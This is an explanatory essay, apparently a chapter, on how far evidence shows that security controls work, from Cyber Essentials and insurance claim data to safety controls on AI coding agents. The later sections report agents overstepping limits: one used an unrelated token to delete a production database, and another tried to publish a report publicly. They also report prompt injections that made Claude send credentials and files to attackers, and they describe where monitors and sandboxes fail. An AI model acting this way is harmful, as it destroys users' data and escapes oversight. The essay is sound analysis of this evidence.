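Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that began in 2014, certifies organisations for having five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W, traces the five controls to a forerunner of the NCSC, which investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of these controls would have stopped them. For the basic certificate, an assessor checks the organisation's self-assessment. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical tests.

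Supporters of the scheme cite three impressive numbers: 99%, 82% and 92%. Only the last is about losses.

*Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a report for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a laboratory study that Such and colleagues published in 2015. The researchers assessed how the five Cyber Essentials controls would affect 200 known vulnerabilities (flaws in software or its settings) that an attacker could exploit over the internet. The controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities, and without them all 200 remained open.

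DSIT also gives a breakdown from a later paper, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), in which 137 vulnerabilities affected at least one of the small firms considered. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these, partly mitigated 29%, and did not mitigate two (1.5%). A partial fix may not stop an attack, so the overall success rate depends a lot on how one counts partial fixes. The conclusion in the paper's abstract covers only remote attacks with "commodity-level tools".

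This research involved no attackers and did not measure losses. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, add that it assumed organisations install updates promptly, which many don't. It also sampled vulnerabilities at random, while real attackers choose those that offer the most gain for the least effort. Only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited. If that share applied to the 137, attackers would use about seven, and an organisation's safety would depend on how well the controls handled those seven. Some attacks, such as persuading an employee to pay a false invoice, need no vulnerability.

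The 82% is the share of 606 current and former users of the scheme, surveyed by DSIT's contractor, who were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. The sample wasn't random, because the firms that issue the certificates passed the survey on to their customers. The contractor also surveyed 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, and they were about as confident in their understanding of security as the certified ones. DSIT suspects that the uncertified organisations are overconfident. If so, the confidence of certified organisations is weak evidence too.

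The users also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme. If so, the certificate might prevent very little harm, even if the controls prevent a lot.

DSIT decided against counting successful attacks, because they are infrequent and organisations may not want to disclose them. The survey's closest measure of outcomes was a question on whether users had seen incidents fall since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risks. Only 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say. On the day DSIT published the survey, cyber security minister Clark said in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that organisations which require the certificate from third parties "experience fewer third party cyber incidents".

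### Where the 92% comes from

*Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024), published by IASME, the company that runs the Cyber Essentials scheme, reported that organisations with the controls in place had made 92% fewer insurance claims. Clark cited the figure a month later and said "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits. In early 2026, a UK government press release presented the 92% as the previous year's figure and added "proving it works".

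According to Anne W, the data come from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. DSIT gives an earlier figure of 80%, based on claims in 2022, and describes the comparison group as organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The statements about the 92% figure describe the comparison group only as organisations "without it". They don't give the number of organisations or claims, or mention any adjustment for size or industry. The underlying data don't appear to be public.

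It is hard to work out who is in the comparison group. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* explains that the free policy starts with the certificate and that nobody can renew it separately, so an organisation with the same policy but no certificate presumably bought it. People who buy insurance often expect to need it and remember that they have it. A firm that opted in on a certification form may have forgotten about its policy by the time somebody breaks into its systems.

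Claims can also miss a lot of harm. The free policy pays at most £25,000, excludes the first £1,000 of a loss, and doesn't cover stolen money or cyber fraud, such as a false invoice. Only organisations with a turnover below £20 million qualify. If the comparison group includes larger organisations, that group would probably make more claims because of their size alone.

A group's claim rate is its incident rate multiplied by the share of incidents that lead to a claim. If certified firms had 60% fewer incidents than other firms and claimed for an incident one fifth as often, their claim rate would be 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the other firms' rate, a reduction of 92%. A 60% reduction in incidents would be an excellent result for five basic controls, but nobody outside the insurer can tell whether the true reduction is 60%, 90% or 10%.

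The insurer could settle part of this by publishing the number of policies and claims in each group, broken down by turnover. Individual cases don't settle it. *Mind the security gap*, a dissertation on the scheme, notes that attackers have compromised well-known UK organisations that held the certificate at the time, but no one claims that it gives complete protection. IASME quotes St James's Place, which requires the higher certificate across its partner network, as reporting about 80% fewer incidents, although other things may have changed in that network over the same period.

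### Which controls go with fewer losses?

In a 2021 review of academic research, Woods and Böhme asked which security measures effectively reduce harm, and concluded that the evidence gave no usable answer. Three years later, Woods and Seymour tried again with industry reports included, because insurers know which of their customers suffered losses. A study had to meet three conditions:

- The data came from real systems that real attackers could reach.
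- The study examined security controls, procedures or technologies as possible causes.
- The outcome mattered to the whole organisation, which excluded results such as whether an antivirus program recognised a particular file.

Woods and Seymour found 18 such studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia, and extracted 128 results that linked a control to an outcome. They didn't average the numbers because the studies used different statistical methods. Instead, they grouped similar controls and looked for those that consistently ranked near the top.

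Managing the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach, came first. An organisation can shrink it by closing unused network ports, removing software it doesn't need and tightening default settings. Installing security updates promptly (patching) came second. One insurer found that customers with a single unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and that those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.7 times as likely.

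The top position is partly an effect of company size. In one study, the number of addresses and domains that web hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security measures explained only another 3%. In another, revenue was the best predictor of claims. A company can't become safer by giving up its customers, so the best predictor of harm is not necessarily the best control. Woods and Seymour distinguish the part of the attack surface that a firm can reduce from the part that comes with doing business, but few of the studies separate the two.

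They also conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. If so, a standard that requires only a yes or no answer for each control leaves out the more useful information, which is how the control is implemented.

Seymour and Woods both have ties to the insurer Coalition. They presented the findings to US insurance regulators in May 2024 in *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024). The agenda lists the presentation as Coalition's, with Seymour under the company and Woods under the University of Edinburgh. Pain and Romanosky (2026) thank both under Coalition's name in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*. The article's disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest, although one of the 18 studies is Coalition's claims report.

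Woods and Seymour discuss the risk of bias in industry data. They find it reassuring that the evidence favours routine maintenance, which is hard to sell, over products. But Coalition's policies include continuous monitoring and alerts about security problems, so the company does sell help with this kind of maintenance. This commercial interest is a reason to want the data behind the ranking, but not to reject the ranking, since rival insurers, brokers and some academics have reported similar results.

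### Questionnaires matched to claims

The most detailed ranking comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, analysts matched customers' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, they calculated what they call its signal strength:

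P(claim, given no control) / P(claim, given the control).

A value of 2 means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to report an event. The table lists some of the results and the share of organisations that had each control.

| Control | Signal strength | Organisations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managing staff's administrator rights on their own computers | 2.92 | 35% |
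| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Aiming to patch high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing exercises at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Aiming to patch critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

The figure for hardening is less certain than it looks because, with 96% adoption, only 40 in every 1,000 organisations lack the control. If four of those 40 and 17 of the other 960 had a claim, the signal strength would be about 5.6. With two fewer claims among the 40, it would be 2.8. The real sample may be larger than 1,000, but the results table doesn't include margins of error.

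The two patching results are also odd because critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet a one-week target for patching high-severity flaws goes with a bigger difference in claims. The quarter of organisations that try to patch even the less dangerous flaws within a week are probably unusually careful about everything. Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation, so the result for one control also reflects whatever else the organisations using it do well.

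By 2025 so many customers had the basic controls that the analysts compared how well customers used them. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with threat-detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, going from no coverage to full coverage would correspond to a 34% lower likelihood (1 − 0.9⁴). Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious event. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the analysis covered thousands of organisations.

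A rehearsal prepares an organisation to respond to a breach, so it is surprising that it should prevent one. Marsh McLennan's explanation is that planning leads to better habits and stronger controls. Alternatively, well-run organisations may both rehearse and avoid breaches, with the rehearsal itself preventing little.

Marsh McLennan has a commercial interest in these results. It earns money from arranging cyber insurance and advising on risk, and it had already told customers to adopt the 12 groups of controls from which it chose the ones to test. The reports encourage customers to invest in the controls, partly to make themselves more attractive to insurers. On the other hand, the company published the 2023 analysis even though multi-factor authentication, one of the controls it had recommended most strongly, did poorly.

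### The authentication puzzle

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone app. Seymour and Woods cite a Microsoft study of work accounts with leaked passwords, in which accounts with multi-factor authentication were 98.56% less likely to be compromised. Yet in the Marsh McLennan analysis, using it for remote access, administrators and sensitive data had a signal strength of only 1.44, which means about 31% fewer claims. Woods and Seymour call it the least effective of the 11 controls tested. It has the lowest of the 11 published values, but the main table lists only the ten strongest results, so weaker ones may be missing.

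Both numbers can be right. One reason is that they measure different things. Microsoft counted accounts, while an insurer counts organisations, and an attacker may need only one account to harm an organisation. Suppose the company has 1,000 accounts and each has a 1% chance per year of falling to an attacker, independently of the others. The chance that at least one falls is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰⁰,

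which is almost 100%. If every account gets multi-factor authentication and the risk per account drops by 98.56%, the chance for the company drops to about 13%. That is still a big improvement, but it is no longer 98.56%.

Partial rollout makes a much larger difference. If the company exempts 50 of the 1,000 accounts, perhaps because an old program can't handle the second step, it can still truthfully report that 95% of its accounts have the control. But the chance that at least one account is compromised rises from 13% to 47%.

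The effectiveness of multi-factor authentication also depends on how it is set up. In the Microsoft study, codes sent by text message were 41% less effective than a dedicated app at protecting accounts with leaked passwords. In a study of Google accounts, multi-factor authentication stopped all automated attacks, but text messages stopped 76% of targeted ones. The association of US insurance regulators (NAIC) warns that attackers routinely get around weak set-ups. It says they use backup methods nobody has switched off, and that stolen session tokens, which keep a user logged in, can work even after a password reset.

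Attackers also have other ways in. If 40% of claims begin with a stolen password, and the company's version of multi-factor authentication stops three quarters of those, claims fall by 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%. That corresponds to a signal strength of 1.43, almost exactly the Marsh McLennan figure. Claims fall by less if some of the blocked attackers then get in through unpatched software.

Confusion about units can also inflate numbers. Pain and Romanosky write that simple measures like multi-factor authentication could have prevented more than 94% of data breaches in 2024. Their footnote describes four of six very large breaches, so the 94% may refer to people notified of a breach rather than to breaches, with most of those people affected by the few very large ones.

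More recent data can't easily resolve the puzzle because few organisations without multi-factor authentication are left to compare. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) puts adoption at close to 90–100% among Marsh McLennan's customers. The analysis instead compares types of multi-factor authentication, and finds 9% fewer breaches among organisations whose type resists phishing than among those whose type doesn't.

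### Why comparing firms can mislead

Of the three questions behind the 1.44, requiring multi-factor authentication for remote access had a signal strength of 1.25, but requiring it for administrators had 0.85, and for sensitive data 0.84. Taken at face value, the 0.85 means that organisations that required it for administrators were about 18% more likely to have a claim. Marsh McLennan interprets values below one as no discernible effect and values above one as a reduction in risk. It would be more consistent to treat both with suspicion, because whatever lowered some values could have raised others.

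Woods and Böhme offer a causal model that helps to explain such results. In their model, whether attackers compromise an organisation depends on its security, its exposure (how much it has that attackers can reach) and the threat it faces. Researchers can't observe any of these directly, so they rely on indicators, such as how quickly a firm patches, how many computers it has or which industry it is in. A study that compares one security indicator with the number of incidents leaves out exposure and threat, which also affect how much a firm invests in security. Woods and Böhme show that such comparisons can make higher security spending, or even installing updates, appear to cause more compromises.

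Suppose a control halves every firm's risk of a claim, but the firms that attackers most want to rob are also the ones most likely to buy it:

| | With the control | Without the control |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive targets | 32 claims from 400 firms (8%) | 16 claims from 100 firms (16%) |
| Other firms | 1 claim from 100 firms (1%) | 8 claims from 400 firms (2%) |
| All firms | 33 claims from 500 firms (6.6%) | 24 claims from 500 firms (4.8%) |

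The signal strength is 4.8/6.6, or 0.73, so the control appears harmful. Banks are a real example, since they invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks. Comparing firms within each row gives the right answer only if the researcher knows which row each firm belongs in.

The bias can also make a control look more effective than it is. In one study of ransomware, 69% of victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it, even though a second login step does nothing to restore encrypted files. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with multi-factor authentication have better security in general, including better ways to recover. These firms probably also have fewer incidents for reasons unrelated to multi-factor authentication.

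Many firms respond to a break-in by buying security products in the following months, so their answers to a later questionnaire will link the new product with a claim it could not have prevented. To rule this out, researchers need to know that the control was in place before the incident.

Insurers also distort the claims data by choosing their customers. They became stricter from 2019 as ransomware spread, and firms without multi-factor authentication risked being refused cover. An insurer that accepted such a firm may have had another reason to consider it safe. The uninsured firms, which might have suffered most from lacking the control, don't appear in the data. Seymour and Woods point out that an effect can disappear from the data soon after someone discovers it, because insurers then avoid the risky customers or require the control.

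Adding more studies doesn't remove these problems. If careful firms patch quickly everywhere, ten studies will all find fewer claims among firms that patch quickly, even if patching has no effect. But there is other evidence for patching. Ransomware gangs scan the internet for newly published flaws, and investigations of individual claims have traced break-ins to flaws for which a patch existed. Because this mechanism is well understood, the correlation is a good reason to patch quickly. It is much weaker evidence of how many claims patching prevents, or of whether it prevents more than multi-factor authentication does.

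### What a randomised trial adds

Woods and Seymour note that none of their 18 studies is as conclusive as a randomised controlled trial can be. Such a trial assigns the security control at random, so careful and careless people, and attractive and unattractive targets, end up in both groups in similar proportions. Researchers then don't have to measure exposure or threat, or even know what else might matter.

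Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran a large trial of this kind at a US hospital system, UC San Diego Health, and published it in 2025 as *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. It went roughly like this:

1. The researchers randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to groups. One group would get no training from the exercise, and the others would get different kinds, such as general tips or interactive questions about the email they had just received.
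2. Over eight months, they sent out ten rounds of harmless emails that imitated phishing.
3. An employee in a training group who clicked on the link immediately saw the training material.
4. The researchers compared how often the groups fell for the emails.

The trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained employees. The wording of the email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, compared with about 31% for a supposed change to the holiday policy. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page.

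Employees who completed the interactive training were 19% less likely to fall for later emails, but the trial didn't randomise who completed it. People who finish an optional exercise are probably more careful than those who close the page, so this comparison has the same weakness as the insurance studies, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

In the 2023 Marsh McLennan analysis, running phishing exercises at least once a year had a signal strength of 1.76, which means 43% fewer claims. The 2025 analysis ranked awareness training and phishing tests fourth among all the controls. The trial measured clicks at one employer, not losses at thousands, so it doesn't prove these results wrong. Exercises might also help in ways it didn't measure, such as getting staff to report suspicious emails sooner. But if training reduces clicks by so little, it probably isn't responsible for most of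 that 43%.

Randomised trials of losses are harder because losses are rare. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of firms with a claim in the two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

firms. The insurer At-Bay reported a claims frequency of 0.12% in an analysis of email systems. At that rate, a trial of a control that halves claims would need about 39,000 firms in each group. That is more than the 31,294 organisations that obtained or renewed a Cyber Essentials certificate in the year to February 2024.

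A smaller trial could be built into the government programme that paid for 311 small organisations in selected sectors to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus in 2023–24. If more organisations apply than the programme can fund, it could choose among them at random and track both those it funds and those it turns away. With so few organisations, there would probably be no insurance claims in either group, but the programme could compare how many known flaws remained unpatched a year later.

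## What can production use of agent controls show?

A company that runs AI agents can collect evidence much faster than an insurer that waits for claims. An agent may complete a thousand sessions a day (a session is one task, from the user's request until the agent finishes), and the company can turn a control on or off for each one. Real use also includes things that laboratory tests tend to leave out, such as vague instructions, pasted emails and unrecommended settings.

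A control's settings can matter more than the control itself. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's experience with its coding agent, Codex, including a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safety checks off. A test with default settings would have missed both problems.

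### A year without an incident

Suppose the gateway's vendor advertises that a customer has used it in production for a year without an incident. By the 3/n rule, the customer would need about 300,000 independent sessions without a leak to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 session in 100,000 leads to one. At 1,000 sessions per working day, that would take 300 working days, a bit more than a year. A customer with 50 sessions per working day would have about 12,500 after a year, which only rules out rates above roughly 1 in 4,200.

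Even 300,000 sessions may provide little evidence about the gateway. If only 40 of them contained a planted instruction that would otherwise have extracted a file, the gateway has stopped just 40 attacks and, by the same rule, could still fail against 7.5% of such attacks. If nobody attacked the agent, the year's sessions provide no evidence of how the gateway handles attacks.

Some leaks may also go unnoticed. If the company would notice only a share d of them, the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d), where n is the number of sessions. With d at 10%, 300,000 sessions without a known leak only rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. Companies that rely on staff to report problems probably have a low d. The news site AiNews reports that OpenAI's automated monitor, which reviews tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs, found every incident that employees had reported and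 others they hadn't.

A control can make harm harder to notice. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, was designed to run code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and operating system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this isolation also kept out the security monitoring software that customers run on their computers. If a customer then recorded fewer incidents, that might be because its software could no longer detect them.

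### How many sessions a comparison needs

To find out whether the gateway reduces leaks, the company has to compare sessions with and without it. Suppose the group without the gateway can expect μ leaks, and the gateway halves the rate, so the other group can expect μ/2. The square root of a count of rare events has a variance of about ¼, whatever the rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, the two square roots have to differ by about 2.8 standard errors:

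√μ − √(μ/2) ≈ 2.8 × √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 1.98, so μ ≈ 46.

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 4.6 million sessions in each group to expect 46 leaks in the group without the gateway. The formula for insurance claims gives almost the same answer, 4.7 million. More common events need far fewer sessions:

| Event whose rate halves | Rate without the change | Sessions in each group | Time for both groups at 1,000 sessions per working day |
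|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 in 100,000 | 4.6 million | About 37 years |
| Near miss | 1 in 1,000 | 46,000 | About 4 months |
| Session with a wrongly blocked file | 3 in 100 | 1,500 | 3 days |

A single company can measure within a week how much a control annoys people, but it may never measure the control's effect on rare leaks. A large developer with millions of sessions could measure both.

### Trying the gateway in real use

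The safest way to begin is usually record-only mode, in which the gateway checks every file but blocks none:

1. For four weeks, the gateway writes down what it would have done with each outgoing file and lets all of them through. There are 8,000 files, and it would have blocked 243.
2. An employee who knows the customers reviews the 243. In 240 cases the file went to a legitimate new customer. In the other three, the assistant had taken a wrong address from an old email.
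3. The same employee checks a random sample of 300 from the 7,757 files that the gateway would have allowed, and finds no leak.

The false positive rate is about 3%. A sample of 300 allowed files contained no leaks, but up to 1% of all allowed files could still be leaks. That would be about 78 files, compared with the three leaks the gateway identified.

Record-only mode also can't show what the agent does after a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues describe seven refused actions in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The company's assistant might instead create a public link, but this behavior would appear only in a trial where the gateway blocks files.

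The next step is a staged rollout, where the company turns on blocking for 5% of staff, then 25%, then everyone, and stops if too much legitimate work fails. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, writes that Cursor slowly rolled out a sandbox for its coding agent to make sure it didn't make the product worse to use. The sandbox restricts which files and network connections the agent can use. A staged rollout can also provide a fair comparison if the company randomly chooses the order in which departments get blocking. If the security team volunteers to go first, the company will be comparing careful people with everyone else.

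Random assignment gives the clearest answer. For the gateway, it would work roughly like this:

1. The software randomly assigns each employee to blocking or record-only mode and keeps them there for the whole trial.
2. Reviewers who don't know an employee's group look for leaks in the mail provider's records and the shared drive's log, which cover both groups equally.
3. The company compares the groups as assigned, even if some employees later got an exemption. People who ask for exemptions probably handle riskier files, so leaving them out would distort the result.

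Assigning individual sessions would require fewer sessions than assigning employees, because one person's sessions resemble each other, but an employee who hits a block in one session may behave differently in the next. With 500 sessions per employee and a correlation of 0.01, the correction used for benchmark cases is 1 + 499 × 0.01, so a trial that assigns employees needs about six times as many sessions. The groups can also affect each other. The trial will overstate the gateway's benefit if a blocked attacker moves on to employees in record-only mode, and understate it if a blocked attack prompts someone to delete the attacker's emails from every inbox.

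A company that has already switched the gateway on for everyone can still compare leaks before and after. This is weaker evidence, partly because companies tend to buy controls after a bad month. Suppose leaks average three a month but reach seven in May. The company installs the gateway in June, and leaks return to three even if the gateway does nothing. It helps to compare many months on each side, and to track an outcome the gateway can't affect, such as invoices the assistant enters wrongly. If leaks and invoice errors both halve, a model update is a more likely explanation than the gateway.

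Near misses can supply evidence before anyone suffers a loss. For example, the assistant might send the price list to a stranger whose address no longer exists. Reviewers would ask which control should have stopped the message and whether anything other than luck did. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but a classifier blocked the attempt. A count of near misses is harder to interpret than individual cases because it also rises when staff get better at reporting them. Near misses help only if somebody acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation.

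### When withholding a control would be unethical

Medical researchers generally randomize treatments only when there is real uncertainty about which is better. A company should apply a similar standard to security controls. If tests have already shown that the gateway stops most leaks with few drawbacks, switching it off for half the staff is hard to justify. The customers whose contracts might leak haven't agreed to take part, and nobody can take back a leaked file. Record-only mode raises the same problem if the company watches a theft happen and lets it continue. One compromise is to keep blocking the most dangerous actions and have a person decide on the doubtful ones. OpenAI's network policy for Codex takes this approach by allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains.

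The company can more easily justify withholding a new detector that it wants to add to the gateway, because everyone keeps the existing protection and the detector may do little except interrupt people. It can also compare two versions of a control, or randomise the order of installation when it can't install the control everywhere at once.

Another substitute is a staged attack. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like ordinary collaboration, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt's set-up steps included a request to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes failed here because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have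 helped.

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with 1,053 paid testers was even safer. A dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt per session, but approving it did no harm. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also reports how their decisions overlapped with the classifier's:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
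|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using the testers' decisions as well as the classifier's would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937. The testers had nothing at stake, so developers working on their own projects might pay more attention.

### What developers have measured

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have published figures from real use. With OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent judges any request to go beyond it.

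| Control | Effect on interruptions | Missed harms | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier | Replaces most approval prompts | 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped | 0.4% in a sample of 10,000 staff tool calls |
| OpenAI's Auto-review, from Trębacz and colleagues | About 200 times fewer stops for human approval | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overstepping | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
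| Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code | 84% fewer permission prompts | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cursor's sandbox, from Haugland | 40% fewer stops | Not reported | Not reported |

Both sandbox results concern interruptions, which are common enough to measure quickly. Fewer prompts may lead people to read the remaining ones more carefully, but neither developer measured whether they did or whether harm changed. Only a third of requests on supported platforms ran inside Cursor's sandbox.

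The 17% miss rate comes from actions that an Anthropic employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Its fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of legitimate calls. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

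In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, Auto-review, which approved 713. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the 713 were harmful. Even if a check of all 713 had found no harm, the true rate of harm among approved actions could be as high as 0.4%. The researchers measured missed harms on synthetic cases because dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's traffic. They also caution that red-teamers had misled Auto-review into approving commands.

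Counting blocks is weak evidence of prevented harm here, as it was for the gateway. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a refusal by the classifier, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 legitimate tool calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.996²⁶), so a classifier that never blocked anything harmful could produce the same figure.

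Anthropic's closest measure of actual harm comes from sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, and it didn't assign users to the two modes at random.

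The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. Those percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would look safer by Anthropic's measure while causing slightly more harm. The real numbers may well favour auto mode, but to show it Anthropic would have to publish harmful sessions as a share of all sessions.

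Both companies built these controls partly because people approve almost every permission prompt. Claude Code users accepted about 93% of prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its August 2026 report. A perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The study with swapped prompts is much better evidence of it because the right answer was always to refuse. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so people seem to engage more with bigger decisions. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

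### A database deleted in nine seconds

In spring 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The sequence below combines the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* with that of Abdelwahab on the blog of Railway, the company's cloud provider:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials.
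2. It found a long-lived access token on disk. The token was unrelated to the task but carried the authority to delete storage.
3. It used the token to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands.
4. Railway immediately deleted the storage volume, which held both the database and its latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but this control didn't cover deletions made through the API.

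One case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent deleted the database anyway, so written rules can't be relied on to stop such an action. The case is also fairly strong evidence that an undo would have reduced the harm, because it is clear how the undo would have worked. PocketOS would still have had an outage, but it could have restored the volume itself within 48 hours.

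The case can't show which missing control matters most. A token limited to the test environment, a confirmation step that the agent couldn't complete, or backups stored elsewhere might each have prevented the loss. The case also doesn't show how often agents delete databases, because nobody reports the sessions that go well.

Early accounts can also be wrong about the damage. Crane first said that three months of reservations were gone, but ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that Railway later recovered the data. Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain itself will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends using activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools.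 These help investigators tell, for example, whether an agent misunderstood its task or followed a planted instruction.

The gap also affected at least one customer besides PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for any backup from before the evening of 13 April 2026, and a Railway employee replies that deletions through the API skip the 48-hour safeguard. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent was involved, but a review of such cases could have identified the gap either way.

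Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions made through its API can now also be undone for 48 hours. Railway could provide unusually good evidence about this control by publishing how many deletions customers reverse and how many of those came through the API, because each reversal is a deletion that somebody didn't want.

### What a TRACE record proves

Field studies depend on records, and an operator could alter them or be mistaken about which controls were on. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification meant to make such records verifiable. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of TRACE.

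TRACE relies on hardware attestation, in which a processor provides signed evidence of what software it is running. If the company's gateway supported TRACE, a session would go roughly like this:

1. The gateway runs in a protected part of the processor whose memory is encrypted, so the cloud provider's staff can't read it.
2. The processor computes a digest of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a key tied to the hardware.
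3. The gateway's software creates a record that combines this evidence with details of the model, the policy and the tool calls.
4. A verifier checks the evidence against the values it expects. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, on which TRACE builds, separates the verifier from the relying party, here a customer who wants to know whether to trust the assistant.

The example record in *TRACE v0.1*, a developer preview, includes a digest of the policy and a field for whether the software was enforcing it. The board that heard the gateway "prevents" leaks could use this field to tell whether the gateway only records violations. The record also contains the number of tool calls and a digest of their transcript. A reader can use the digest to check that nobody has changed the transcript, but still needs the transcript itself to find out what the agent did.

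In *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026), OPAQUE's chief executive says of AI agents that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". The proof covers only actions that reach the recording software. TRACE's reference implementation records at the point where an agent calls tools over MCP, so a script that opens its own network connection might leave no entry. Khare notes that records from AgentTrace, a separate recording tool, can also be intact but incomplete.

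A complete record of an agent's session could show only permitted activity even if the session leaked data. Anthropic learned from an outside researcher that Claude Cowork could send a user's files to an attacker through an approved domain. Hidden instructions in a document told Claude to upload the files to Anthropic's own service, using a key for the attacker's account. The allowlist permitted the upload, as designed, because Cowork needs that service to function. An authentic TRACE record of such a session would show the approved policy in force and an ordinary, permitted request. Anthropic has since changed the control to reject keys that don't belong to the user's session.

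A TRACE record also can't replace a baseline run, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the gateway. In a field study, it may be most useful for confirming how many sessions ran with the gateway blocking files and how many ran in record-only mode. Someone would still have to find and count the leaks in both groups.

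## How is the evidence combined, and when does it expire?

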